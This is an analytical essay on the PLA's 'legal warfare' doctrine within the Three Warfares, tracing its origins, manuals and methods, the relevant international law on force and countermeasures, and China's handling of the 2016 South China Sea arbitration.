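# Legal warfare in the PLA's "Three Warfares" and how Beijing would use it against a case for disabling China's AI programme

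## The Three Warfares: where the concept came from and what it covers

Legal warfare (*falü zhan*) is the Chinese People's Liberation Army's (PLA's) term for using law to justify its own side, accuse the opponent and narrow what the opponent can do, in support of military aims. Together with public opinion warfare and psychological warfare, it makes up the "Three Warfares" (*san zhan*), which the PLA wrote into its regulations in 2003. Western interest in the concept grew largely out of the South China Sea dispute, but it is now also relevant to competition over artificial intelligence (AI). Some Western strategists argue that states should deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. A government that carried out such a threat against China would have to defend the act in law. Beijing would contest that defence, and PLA writing on legal warfare gives some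 idea of how.

### Political work and the regulations

The Three Warfares belong to "political work", which has no close counterpart in Western armies. The PLA serves the Chinese Communist Party, which runs it through political officers who work beside the commanders. An official text in China Daily (2003) defines political work as the Party's "ideological and organizational work" in the armed forces and the guarantee of its absolute leadership over them. Most of this work concerns the loyalty, morale and promotion of the PLA's own troops. One task is directed at opponents, and Chinese texts call it disintegrating the enemy's forces. Gong Fangbin (2004) traced it to the civil wars in *Bringing the Fighting Function of Political Work into Full Play*, an article for the army newspaper PLA Daily. He recalled the 17,000 Nationalist soldiers who changed sides at Ningdu in 1931, and claimed that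 over two million more later defected, accepted reorganisation or laid down their arms.

On 5 December 2003 the Party leadership issued revised Political Work Regulations, under which political officers were to "organize public opinion warfare, psychological warfare, and legal warfare". Mattis (2018), in *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective*, points out that the drafters put this line into a passage on the "combat function" of political work that had changed little since at least 1963. To that extent they were renaming existing work, though legal warfare was new. Pan (2013), in *A Study on the Function and Exercise of PLA's "Three Warfares"*, published in Taiwan's Defense Journal, traces Communist propaganda and psychological operations to 1927, but treats legal warfare as a product of modern war and of the attention that states now pay to the law of armed conflict.

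PLA writers had by then spent a decade studying American wars. Dean Cheng's *Winning Without Fighting* (2012) summarises what they noticed. In 1991 Washington had United Nations authority for both sanctions and force against Iraq. Over Kosovo in 1999 it had none and relied on NATO's backing. In 2003 it argued that Iraq had violated earlier UN resolutions, and it warned Iraqi generals directly that they could be prosecuted if they used weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese writers found those warnings especially disturbing. They also thought that Iraq had won the legal argument in 2003 by keeping Washington from getting UN approval, but had still lost the war. Mattis adds that the PLA had an internal motive, because it was cutting political education hours and wanted its commissars to matter more in war. Gong's article fits that explanation. He complained that leaders attended to peacetime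 stability, neglected wartime political work and thought too little about the enemy.

In August 2005, the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, approved "outlines" for the three warfares. Pan reports that these set out principles, main tasks, basic methods and command arrangements. The PLA has not released them. Elsa Kania writes in *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* (China Brief, 2016) that the concept has been a formal part of officers' education and training since the outlines.

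The regulations were revised again in August 2010. Article 17, as Pan quotes it, made the General Political Department responsible for leading the whole force in the Three Warfares: writing policy, guiding training, building specialists and equipment, and organising operations with the other general departments under one plan. In *A Study of the PLA's 2010 Revision of the Political Work Regulations* (2011), Chen Chin-ping, a Taiwanese officer and lecturer, reads the new text as also making the Three Warfares part of the political work that troops do on missions, a category that already included counter-terrorism, peacekeeping and disaster relief.

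Xi Jinping's military reform of 2016 replaced the General Political Department with a Political Work Department directly under the CMC. Chen Chin-ping (2018), in *The Organisation of the "Three Warfares" before and after Xi Jinping's Military Reform*, found that the three warfares were divided among three bodies. In his analysis, the new department's propaganda bureau kept public opinion warfare. Psychological warfare went to the Strategic Support Force, a branch for space, cyber and electronic operations that Beijing dissolved in 2024. Legal warfare went to the CMC's Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The leadership revised the political work regulations again in February 2021, but the PLA did not publish the full text (Chen and Chuang 2021, *Reading the PLA's 2021 Revision of the Political Work Regulations*), so outsiders cannot confirm whether this division still holds.

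### What each warfare does

Pan takes his definitions from a 2011 textbook by Wang Xingsheng of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Public opinion warfare uses the media to raise the fighting spirit of one's own side, distort the enemy's reading of the situation and weaken its will. Psychological warfare seeks to influence the thinking and behaviour of chosen targets through argument, intimidation and appeals to emotion. Legal warfare uses law as a weapon to gain what the textbook calls superiority in legal principle, along with political initiative and military victory. It includes tasks that would be familiar to military lawyers anywhere, such as advising commanders in wartime and teaching soldiers the laws of war, as well as unfamiliar ones such as the "legal offensive".

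Cheng quotes a plainer definition from a 2006 interview in China's Legal Daily. It describes legal warfare as arguing that one's own side is obeying the law, criticising the other side for breaking it, and making a case for one's own side where it has broken the law too. Many governments do the last of these, though few Western officials would say so openly.

PLA authors insist that the three warfares depend on one another. Lawyers need the media to carry their charges, propagandists need the charges as material, and both need psychological guidance on whom to target. The 1991 Gulf War offers an example, although the Iraqis did not use the Chinese terms. American aircraft bombed the al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. Washington called it a command post; Iraqi officials called it a civilian shelter, as Chinese writers still do. The legal charge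 that the United States had attacked civilians became a news story, and television pictures carried it around the world. The story then weakened American will, and the United States suspended air strikes that Iraq's air defences had failed to stop. Cheng cites the suspension as a case of fear of legal sanction, and of losing public support, restraining a stronger military.

### Lawfare and the dispute over scope

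English-speaking writers usually call legal warfare "lawfare", a word that Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer, brought into wide use with a 2001 essay. Cheng quotes the essay's description of "a cynical manipulation of the rule of law", by which an opponent who cannot win on the battlefield erodes public support for the war. By 2008 Dunlap was defining lawfare neutrally, as the use or misuse of law in place of conventional military methods to achieve an operational goal. Under that definition, insurgents, democracies and courts can all practise it.

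The PLA's term overlaps with Dunlap's but differs in two ways. Dunlap describes law as a substitute for force, while the PLA's texts describe using law alongside force, before, during and after its use. Cheng reports the view that legal warfare cannot be decisive without military capability. The second difference is in the law covered. American discussions of lawfare centre on accusations about how troops fight and usually treat the lawfulness of the war itself as a separate matter, while Chinese writers put the justification for going to war near the centre. Cheng adds that Chinese writers hardly ever regard legal warfare as a misuse of law, which he attributes to a long Chinese habit of treating law as a tool of rulers. He may overstate the influence of that habit, since the same PLA writers say they learned much of the method by watching Americans.

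How far legal warfare extends beyond war is harder to settle. Cheng reads it as occurring only in the context of actual warfare, and says that "legal disputes and proceedings in a non-military context are not legal warfare". But that context includes preparation before the fighting and the consolidation of gains afterwards, and Cheng counts the 2005 Anti-Secession Law on Taiwan and China's unusual readings of the law of the sea as preparation. Because preparation can begin years before a war that may never come, this limit excludes less than it first appears to.

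Some PLA authors never accepted even that limit. Pan quotes Wang Xingsheng, in a 2004 volume, as saying that the Three Warfares had spread beyond the battlefield and were now part of international political struggle from beginning to end. Kania finds the same breadth in later works. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential PLA text, recommends the Three Warfares for political and diplomatic contests as well as wars, and a 2014 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University extends them to peacekeeping, escorting ships and closing borders. She cautions that such books reflect the thinking of influential institutions and are not official doctrine. Cheng's limit accurately describes one strand of PLA writing, but the broader view is at least as old.

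Many Western writers go further and apply the label to nearly any legal step Beijing takes. Kania's own article treats statements by China's ambassador in Washington about the South China Sea arbitration as part of the Three Warfares. Other writers count Beijing's founding of Sansha City in 2012 to administer islands in that sea. By the same logic, a Foreign Ministry protest, a Commerce Ministry export rule and a Ministry of Justice filing would all count as warfare.

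Mattis thinks this reverses the hierarchy. The PLA is the Party's army, and it plays a modest part in the Party's work of shaping foreign opinion. The United Front Work Department cultivates sympathetic figures abroad, the Ministry of State Security works through academic fronts and think tanks, and state television has hundreds of journalists overseas. He notes that the PLA clearly did not lead on Sansha, and that when Chinese vessels intercepted the US Navy ship Bowditch, the Foreign Ministry and the propaganda authorities supplied the rebuttals and the legal rationale. He sees the Three Warfares as only the PLA's way of sorting its own tasks, and thinks analysts who want to know what Beijing intends should read Party congress reports, laws and leaders' speeches before military textbooks.

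He is right about who does the work, especially in legal matters, where the civilian ministries do most of the talking. PLA authors would probably not object. A 2007 textbook that Pan cites places the strategic level of the Three Warfares under the Party centre and the CMC, with the armed forces running only the campaign and tactical levels. The military texts are still useful for showing what officers expect law to do in a conflict, but they cannot show that a particular Foreign Ministry statement came out of a military plan. The label also does not settle whether the statement is correct, because a government can make a sound legal argument for entirely strategic reasons.

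### The rules on force and on state responsibility

Judging such arguments requires some knowledge of international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Council, and its right to self-defence lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

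Lawyers disagree about what counts as an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, so a state can suffer unlawful force without having the right to respond with force. The United States has long rejected this distinction.

They disagree more sharply about timing. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state must wait until an attack has begun. The United States, Britain and several other states hold that an older customary right survived the Charter and lets a state strike first against an imminent attack, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set the classic test after a British raid in 1837 destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment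 for deliberation". Since 2001 some American and British lawyers have loosened this test, asking whether a government is facing its last chance to stop an attack it has good reason to expect. Preventive force goes beyond either version because it is used against a danger that may arise later, and most international lawyers hold it unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. A state must show that peaceful means would not have been enough, and it may use only the force needed to halt or repel the attack. The law of armed conflict governs the fighting itself, whoever started it, and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian property.

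The main text on conduct short of force is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary international law. They start from attribution, the finding that a particular state is responsible for an act because its own organs, or people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, carried it out.

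When one state wrongs another, the injured state may take countermeasures to make the wrongdoer stop. These are acts that would normally break its own obligations, such as suspending a treaty. The injured state must ordinarily call on the wrongdoer to comply first, and its response must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. Because countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has committed a breach, a state that misidentifies the wrongdoer acts unlawfully itself.

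A state can plead necessity without a prior breach by the other state. This plea is separate from the necessity requirement that limits self-defence. It may excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped to create the peril cannot use the plea, and one that succeeds may still owe compensation. The International Court of Justice accepted the rule in a 1997 case over Hungary's abandonment of a dam project on the Danube, but rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers it feared were too uncertain and too distant. The plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression. It would therefore be unlikely to help a government that bombed a foreign site. A government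 that damaged the site by means short of force could make the argument, but would have to prove that the peril was imminent and that nothing else would have worked.

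## What PLA manuals teach about legal warfare

Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's methods of legal warfare comes from its textbooks. The most detailed one in English is *Legal Warfare: 100 Cases*, a 619-page training text that the PLA's press published in 2004, the year after the revised regulations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, released the translation on 4 May 2026 as part of "In Their Own Words", a series of translated Chinese military documents. The Washington Times (2026) printed extracts two days later.

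Specialists already knew the book. Cheng drew on the Chinese edition for his 2012 Heritage Foundation paper, which gives the author's name as Zong Wenshen. This is almost certainly Cong Wensheng, a Chinese scholar whom Chung Yung-fu (2007) discusses in *The Research and Practice of PLA's Law War*, an article for the journal of Taiwan's Fu Hsing Kang College, which trains political warfare officers. The definition of legal warfare that Cheng attributes to Zong uses the same Chinese formula as the one Chung attributes to Cong, roughly "controlling the enemy through law or by means of law". Cong's insistence that legal victory is not the fundamental aim also appears in the newspaper's extracts.

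Other PLA texts give more detail. Liu Kexin's *Study Volume on Legal Warfare* (2006), published by the PLA's National Defense University Press, sorts the methods of legal warfare into types. Later works include the 2013 and 2014 textbooks, a volume on joint campaigns from the Academy of Military Science (2012), and the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2015).

### Law in the service of military victory

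In Chung's summary, Cong says legal warfare targets enemies, including separatists and armed groups at home and foreign powers that interfere unlawfully. It may also involve winning over third countries. Officers combine domestic law, international law, the law of war and sometimes the enemy's own domestic law with propaganda and psychological pressure. The aim is to win the military struggle and consolidate the gains afterwards, and a side with enough military strength may sometimes win without fighting.

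Cong ranks military success above legal success. In the extracts, he writes that legal warfare does not simply aim at legal victory, "nor is it pinning hope on court judgments to win". Its purpose is to help the armed forces win. He also observes that the parties to a war apply different laws with different effect, which gives each side considerable choice over which rules to invoke. An officer trained on this text would have little reason to see an adverse judgment as a defeat if it did not change the military situation.

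The book is probably less violent than the newspaper made it sound. The newspaper reported a plan to use law to "shock, deter" and coerce opponents as part of lethal military action. In what looks like the same passage, which Chung gives at greater length, law relies on shock, deterrence and coercion because it has no physical destructive power, and it works on political will and morale. Chung adds that the "war" in "legal warfare" is a figure of speech and, strictly speaking, should be distinguished from combat.

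The later texts discuss choosing among rules more openly. Kania lists four principles for legal warfare from the 2015 *Science of Military Strategy*: treat the national interest as the highest standard, respect the basic principles of law, centre the work on military operations, and master the rules so as to use them flexibly. The first two were apparently seen as compatible, but the word "highest" suggests that the national interest would prevail if they conflicted.

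Chung found PLA scholars applying the same idea to the law of armed conflict. They ask for "strict" observance, which means obeying the rules and making the enemy obey them. They also ask for "flexible" observance, which means avoiding the disadvantages of rigid compliance, looking for places where the law is outdated or silent, and choosing the rules that help. Looking for gaps is normal legal work, but one narrow definition that Chung reports goes further and includes evading the law of war in some respects to achieve an operational purpose.

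Other evidence suggests that the PLA also aims to comply with the law. Yu Zhengshan, another Chinese scholar in Chung's survey, lists the humanitarian value of law first among the values legal warfare should realise. The PLA also has lawyers for ordinary legal advice. By Chung's count, in the mid-2000s it had more than 250 legal advisory offices at corps level and above and about 2,000 registered military lawyers. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make such advisers available to commanders. These lawyers could restrain Chinese troops as well as build cases against foreign ones.

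### The methods

PLA authors list different methods of legal warfare. Liu Kexin describes deterrence, strikes and counterattacks, and Cheng's other Chinese sources add sanctions. Wang Xia, whom Chung quotes, lists those four plus restraint and protection. The names come from ordinary combat. The categories overlap, so a single announcement can be both a strike and a deterrent.

Legal deterrence (*falü weishe*) means warning opponents that one's side is examining their conduct for breaches of the law of armed conflict. The model is Washington's 2003 threat to prosecute Iraqi generals. The threat is aimed at individuals, who may have to answer for their actions after their government falls. Cheng thinks the PLA might send similar messages to American and allied commanders to dissuade them from attacking infrastructure or transport. This is his forecast, and he cites no PLA plan.

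A legal strike accuses the enemy of breaking international or domestic law in its operations. Beijing did this before the term existed, when it charged the United States with illegally occupying Taiwan and the nearby islands during the Kinmen crisis of 1958. Accusations about the conduct of fighting need a real or apparent violation. Cheng expects PLA lawyers to concentrate on finding breaches by opposing forces. He also reports American worries that an enemy might provoke such breaches, as Iraqi forces did in 2003 by deploying near mosques and hospitals.

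A legal counterattack answers the enemy's legal case. For Liu, this means exposing the enemy's distortions of international law, contrasting its conduct with one's own and obstructing its legal moves. Chinese writers outside the PLA manuals use the idea more loosely. Han Yong (2026), in an article on the Diaoyu Islands translated by the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, describes a counterattack made up largely of official acts. Japan administers the islands, which it calls the Senkakus. China announced baselines around them for measuring its territorial sea, sent patrol ships and filed the baseline coordinates with the United Nations. Han calls this sequence a "rights protection chain" and concludes that international law increasingly gives more weight to actual control than to historical evidence, which helps to explain the patrols.

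Sanctions (*zhicai*, a word that also covers punishment in general) interested Chinese writers because of their reach. The Security Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq bound all of Iraq's trading partners, including governments that might have opposed the measure. China cannot easily copy this. Its veto protects it from Council sanctions, but the American veto prevents it from turning the Council against Washington. Beijing has to rely on its own laws, which bind only the people and companies it can reach.

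Chinese writers use "restraint" to mean using law to keep the enemy from weapons and tactics it would otherwise choose. Cheng gives American examples. The Pentagon reportedly gave up some cyberattacks on Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia in 1999 because others might have called them war crimes. Early in the Afghan war, commanders reportedly refused permission for a drone strike on Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, because there were civilians in his convoy. The legal scholar Gary Solis blames the commander and his rules of engagement for that decision, and enemy lawyers played no part in either case. The examples show that law can restrain a strong military, but not that an opponent can produce that restraint on demand.

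Protection means defending one's own side against the same treatment, and the reported training for it is much like what Western armies teach. According to an August 2004 PLA Daily report that Chung reproduces, troops in the Nanjing Military Region, which faced Taiwan, studied how to respond to false surrenders, misuse of protective emblems and human shields. Troops in the Lanzhou region studied how to guard against unlawful tactics and preserve evidence.

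### Before, during and after the fighting

PLA writers sum up the sequence in a slogan. In one of two slightly different versions that Chung gives, law goes ahead of the troops, the troops act according to law, and law keeps advancing after the troops have stopped.

Before a war, the state passes the domestic laws that it will later cite, and publicises them abroad. Cheng quotes a Chinese article on the need for foreigners to recognise Chinese legal views, and says PRC writers consider preparing the legal battlefield as important as preparing the physical one. These writers also want military lawyers, and scholars with enough international standing for foreign audiences to take their opinions seriously. Wang Xia's first recommendation is to create law and so be the first to state a position.

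Cheng worries more about another task, studying the laws of third countries for weaknesses. American forces in Asia depend on foreign bases, and a lawsuit might delay their use. He imagines motions in American courts under the War Powers Act or environmental law, and challenges in Japan based on its pacifist constitution. Some plaintiffs might have no connection with China. The 2004 book supports the general idea, since it includes the use of an enemy's domestic courts. The specific lawsuits are Cheng's hypothetical examples, and he concedes that a Japanese court ruling of this kind may be unlikely.

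During fighting, legal warfare aims to weaken the will of the enemy's troops and civilians, encourage one's own side and win foreign sympathy. Major General Liu Jiaxin, then head of the PLA's Xi'an Political Academy, described it in roughly those terms in 2004 and called it a "second battlefield". Officers accuse the enemy of crimes, supervise their own troops' conduct and look for legal differences among the enemy's allies. Such differences slowed NATO's decisions during its air campaign over Kosovo, because its 19 members reviewed targets separately under their national laws and disagreed. Yugoslavia had not spent years beforehand trying to exploit those disagreements, but Cheng fears that China would.

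When the fighting stops, legal staff collect evidence, bring charges against the enemy and rebut the enemy's charges. They also have to deal with prisoners, new borders and occupied territory. The 2004 book extends legal warfare to stabilising conquered areas and winning over their inhabitants, partly through the courts. The law of occupation requires some of this of any occupying army, but it does not allow the occupier to annex the territory.

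Troops practised the whole sequence in 2004. An artillery regiment in the Chengdu Military Region ran an online exercise in which political staff explained the legal case to soldiers before the battle. During it they publicised unlawful enemy acts and policed discipline, and afterwards they supervised the transfer of prisoners and the requisitioning of civilian property. In the mountains of northern Guangdong, officers trained in law, journalism and psychology wrote several sets of plans for the three warfares to accompany a larger operation. All these accounts come from the army's own newspaper, which had reason to present the new regulations as a success.

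The 2012 textbook on joint campaigns starts legal warfare much later than Cong does. According to Kania in the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Implications of the Three Warfares for Taiwan*, the textbook assigns public opinion and psychological warfare to the build-up before an offensive. Legal warfare joins them once the offensive is under way, when the commander wants to exploit early success and break the defenders' will. The book covers campaigns to blockade and to assault an island, for which Taiwan is the obvious target. The likeliest explanation for the later start is that a campaign commander does not write national legislation and inherits whatever legal case the government has already made.

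### Lessons from Kinmen, the Gulf War and Iraq

In August 1958 the PLA began a heavy bombardment of Kinmen, a small island a few miles off the Fujian coast that the government in Taiwan has held since 1949. On 4 September, while the shelling continued, Beijing declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and demanded that American ships obtain its permission before entering. Cong treats this as a key case of legal warfare.

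Washington, which recognised only a three-mile limit at the time, rejected the declaration's 12-mile claim and continued to escort Taiwanese supply convoys as far as the three-mile line. But Beijing could now describe an escort mission in what Washington considered the high seas as an intrusion into Chinese waters, without firing on an American ship. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) allows a 12-mile territorial sea, and the United States adopted that limit in 1988. The United States and most other maritime powers reject China's demand for permission, holding that warships may pass innocently through a territorial sea without asking, though a minority of states side with China.

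PLA writers learned from the 1991 Gulf War how much a good legal position can help the side that is already stronger. Washington cited its UN mandate and used legal arguments to defend its most criticised attacks, including the bombing of Iraqi troops as they retreated from Kuwait. Afterwards the Pentagon reported to Congress on the role of the law of war in the campaign. Chung notes that the report's legal appendix opened with a statement by Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, praising the value of that law in making decisions. His endorsement was useful to Chinese officers who wanted a larger role for legal work.

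The same writers concluded from the 2003 war that such a position does little to help the weaker side. In their view, Iraq had the better legal case and still gained nothing. They attribute this partly to public opinion, since the United States had spent more than a decade presenting Saddam Hussein as a monster and no government was therefore willing to support him openly. They also blame Iraq's military weakness, from which Cong concludes that law needs armed strength behind it.

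Most international lawyers shared the Chinese view that the invasion of Iraq was unlawful without a new Security Council resolution, and Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called it illegal in 2004. Washington and London argued that Iraq's breaches of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived the Council's earlier permission to use force.

The claim that Iraq gained nothing is more doubtful. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament declined to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, and the lack of a UN mandate was one of the objections. The Pentagon had to send a division by another route. The war's legal weakness also made it harder for Washington to recruit allies. None of this saved the Iraqi government, so Cong's main point stands, but a stronger country such as China, in the same legal position, might gain a good deal from such refusals.

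Chung draws a different lesson from the same war. Even when a government has prepared its justification for years and is winning the legal contest, a few undisciplined soldiers can lose it by giving the enemy its best material. Iraqi television showed captured Americans, in breach of the Geneva Conventions, and drew condemnation. American guards then abused Iraqi prisoners and did more lasting damage to their own side.

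### Why PLA writers look to the United States

The PLA's American examples also include a peacetime law, the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 statute under which Washington supplies Taiwan with defensive arms. Chinese writers object that the United States is using its own domestic law to justify, or even require, interference in China's internal affairs. They have a point in principle, because a state cannot excuse a breach of international law by citing its own legislation. But whether the arms sales breach international law depends on Taiwan's status, which is disputed. Chung writes that one of Beijing's reasons for passing the 2005 Anti-Secession Law was to create a counterweight to the American statute.

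Chinese critics also describe the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, which a 1999 law requires, as legal warfare in support of propaganda about a "China threat". The term adds little here, because legislatures routinely order reports from their armed forces, and a reporting requirement does not make the findings true or false.

Chinese and Western military writers each tend to describe the other side as ahead in legal warfare. Crispin Smith's *Chinese Lawfare in Conflict* (2025) describes China as arguably the world's leading practitioner of lawfare and possibly its true founder. Writers who want their own service to pay more attention to law have a reason to reach this conclusion, and Smith calls his article "a call to action".

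The term "legal warfare" fits the PLA more closely than it fits the United States. The PLA has a doctrine, a chain of command and a training programme for it. Cheng points out that American diplomats usually make their country's offensive legal arguments, often without coordinating them with the armed forces or thinking of them as warfare. But the United States has far more experience of fighting wars while defending them in law, so PLA writers could fairly regard it as a leading practitioner, even though it had no doctrine for them to copy.

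### What the texts can prove

These books are teaching material. A guide in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, divides Chinese military sources into works on strategy; works on campaigns; service-level tactics and encyclopedias; and everything outside the textbooks. It treats *The Science of Military Strategy* as the benchmark, but even that book is not official doctrine, and a casebook on one speciality carries less authority. The 2005 outlines, which have not been released, would come closer to instructions.

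Many of the texts are also old. Cong and Liu wrote before the 2016 reform broke up the department that ran legal warfare, and Cong wrote before the outlines existed. The main ideas have changed less than the organisation. The 2014 and 2015 textbooks still tie legal work to military operations and call for preparation in peacetime. This is some evidence that officers kept learning roughly the same lessons for a decade, though textbook authors also copy one another.

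The Kinmen case dates from 1958, 45 years before the PLA adopted the term "legal warfare". Cong's description of it as a classic example shows what instructors admired in 2004, which may differ from what Mao's government intended. Most of the other well-known cases come from American wars. Smith notes that the PLA has not fought a large war against another state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no modern record of how it would use these methods in combat. His account of Chinese lawfare in wartime, like Cheng's, is therefore a prediction.

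Outsiders can check the manuals against China's peacetime conduct, but a match between a manual and an event doesn't prove that one caused the other. The Anti-Secession Law, which China passed in March 2005, fits Cong's 2004 advice to prepare the legal ground before any fighting, but Chung's chronology suggests that the doctrine did not produce the law. Chinese specialists on Taiwan had proposed a law on national unification since at least 1999, and members of the national legislature called for an anti-secession law in March 2000, more than three years before legal warfare entered the PLA's regulations.

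## The South China Sea: rejecting a judgment and legislating in its place

The South China Sea dispute has run long enough that Beijing's legal arguments can be compared with their results. China refused to take part in an arbitration that the Philippines brought in 2013 and declared the judgment void when it lost. It then issued laws and regulations under which its coast guard polices the disputed waters.

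### The Philippine case and China's refusal

China claims all the islands and reefs of the South China Sea, and its maps enclose most of the sea in a broken line, usually of nine dashes. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan claim parts of the same area. Several governments keep garrisons in the Spratly Islands, a widely scattered group of islets and reefs west of the Philippine island of Palawan. Scarborough Shoal, which China calls Huangyan Dao, is a lone atoll about 120 nautical miles from Luzon, the main Philippine island. A few of its rocks stay above water at high tide. China has controlled access to the shoal since a standoff with Philippine ships in 2012.

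Both countries have ratified UNCLOS. The treaty gives a coastal state sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and, beyond that, an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) reaching up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. In the EEZ, the state controls fishing, oil and gas but must let foreign ships sail freely. UNCLOS also commits its members to binding settlement of many disputes about its meaning. Article 298 lets a state exclude a few sensitive categories, and on 25 August 2006 China excluded all of them, including disputes over sea boundaries, historic title, military activities and some law enforcement. Britain, France and Russia have also used the article to exclude some kinds of dispute.

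The Philippines began its case against China on 22 January 2013. By August, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case record, China had sent a note saying it did not accept the arbitration. Under UNCLOS, a case can proceed without one of the parties, but by staying out China gave up its say in choosing the five arbitrators. Manila named one, and Shunji Yanai, the Japanese judge who was then president of the UN's law of the sea tribunal, appointed the other four. Chinese officials later cited his nationality as a sign of bias.

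On 7 December 2014 Beijing published a position paper arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, and insisted that the paper did not count as taking part. This let China present its case in public without answering questions about it. The arbitrators treated the paper as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on jurisdiction in July 2015. Because UNCLOS requires a tribunal to satisfy itself that an unopposed claim is well founded, they also appointed their own experts and searched British and French archives for old surveys of the reefs.

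### Whether the tribunal could hear the case

The registry's summary of the ruling, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), sets out China's objections and the tribunal's answers. Beijing argued that the real dispute was about sovereignty over islands, which UNCLOS does not govern. The tribunal agreed that China and the Philippines disagree about sovereignty but found that it could answer the Philippines' questions without deciding who owns the islands. Beijing also argued that the Philippines had promised to negotiate, notably in a 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The tribunal held that the declaration was a political document and did not rule out other means of settlement.

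China's main argument rested on its 2006 opt-out, which excluded boundary disputes. Beijing said that even if the case concerned the sea, its subject was an integral part of drawing a boundary between the two countries' zones. The tribunal distinguished entitlement, which is whether a piece of land generates a maritime zone at all, from delimitation, which is drawing a line where two states' zones overlap. Courts often settle entitlement on the way to delimitation, but a dispute about entitlement can also arise by itself.

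That distinction did not settle jurisdiction over several Philippine claims, which assumed that certain waters lay in the Philippine EEZ. If any Spratly island that China claims had an EEZ of its own, the zones would overlap and the opt-out would bar those claims. The arbitrators therefore had to classify the Spratly features before they knew whether they could hear this part of the case. They found that none generated more than a 12-mile territorial sea, so there was no overlap to delimit. The reasoning is coherent, but it makes jurisdiction depend on a contested question of substance, and critics of the award have concentrated on that point.

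The other exclusions gave China only limited protection. The one for historic title did not apply, because the arbitrators read the term to mean sovereignty over bays and other waters near the shore, and China was claiming resources far out at sea. They accepted that the exclusion for military activities barred them from ruling on the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a grounded ship and Chinese vessels obstruct their supplies. But that exclusion did not cover China's artificial islands, because Chinese leaders had repeatedly said that the building work was not military.

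### The award of 12 July 2016

The tribunal held unanimously that UNCLOS had extinguished any historic rights to resources that conflicted with other countries' EEZs. It also doubted that China had ever held such rights. Chinese crews had long sailed and fished in these waters, but so had others, and the arbitrators found no evidence that China had ever kept anyone else out. China therefore had no legal basis for claiming more within the nine-dash line than UNCLOS allows.

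Under Article 121, "rocks which cannot sustain human habitation or economic life of their own" have no EEZ. The tribunal held that a feature avoids this rule only if, in its natural condition, it could support either a stable community or economic activity that neither relied on outside supplies nor consisted purely of extraction. It did not count visiting fishermen, the Japanese guano miners of the 1920s and 1930s, or garrisons that depend on supply ships. On this test, every high-tide feature in the Spratlys is a rock with no EEZ.

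The tribunal also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, built an artificial island at Mischief Reef without Philippine permission, and severely damaged coral at seven sites. It found that Chinese authorities knew Chinese fishermen were taking endangered turtles, corals and giant clams and failed to stop them, and that Chinese law enforcement ships had created a serious risk of collision at Scarborough Shoal.

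The arbitrators did not decide who owns Scarborough Shoal, though press reports still get this wrong. The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026), for example, states that the ruling rejected China's sovereignty claims. The tribunal held that the shoal is a rock with a 12-mile territorial sea, which belongs to whichever state owns the shoal. It also found that fishermen from the Philippines, China and other countries had traditional rights to fish there, and that China had violated those rights by shutting Filipinos out after May 2012. The arbitrators added that Manila would be equally at fault if it shut out the Chinese.

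Beijing declared the award "null and void" the same day, which is its weakest legal position. Under Article 288 of UNCLOS, a tribunal settles disputes about its own jurisdiction, and under Article 296 its decision is final. Otherwise a government could escape any judgment by claiming that the judges had no jurisdiction. China accepted those articles when it ratified the treaty in 1996. But other powers have behaved in much the same way. The United States withdrew from *Nicaragua v. United States* after losing on jurisdiction, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

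### The 2018 critique

The fullest Chinese reply came in May 2018, when the Chinese Society of International Law, a professional association close to the government, published a critical study of more than 500 pages in the Chinese Journal of International Law. The study was in effect the defence China had declined to file. It repeated the objections to jurisdiction and then argued the merits, which the 2014 paper had largely left alone.

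The society's most ambitious argument is that China's rights come from whole groups of islands. The tribunal had held that UNCLOS provides no basis for a group such as the Spratlys to generate zones as a unit. Only archipelagic states, those made up entirely of islands, may enclose a whole group within baselines. The society replied that UNCLOS does not cover the outlying island groups of mainland states, and that custom allows such a state to treat a group as one. Some state practice supports this, since Ecuador has drawn straight lines around the Galápagos and Denmark around the Faroes. But the comparison is poor, because those are compact groups of sizeable islands with one undisputed owner, while the Spratlys are mostly reefs, scattered over a wide sea and held by rival governments.

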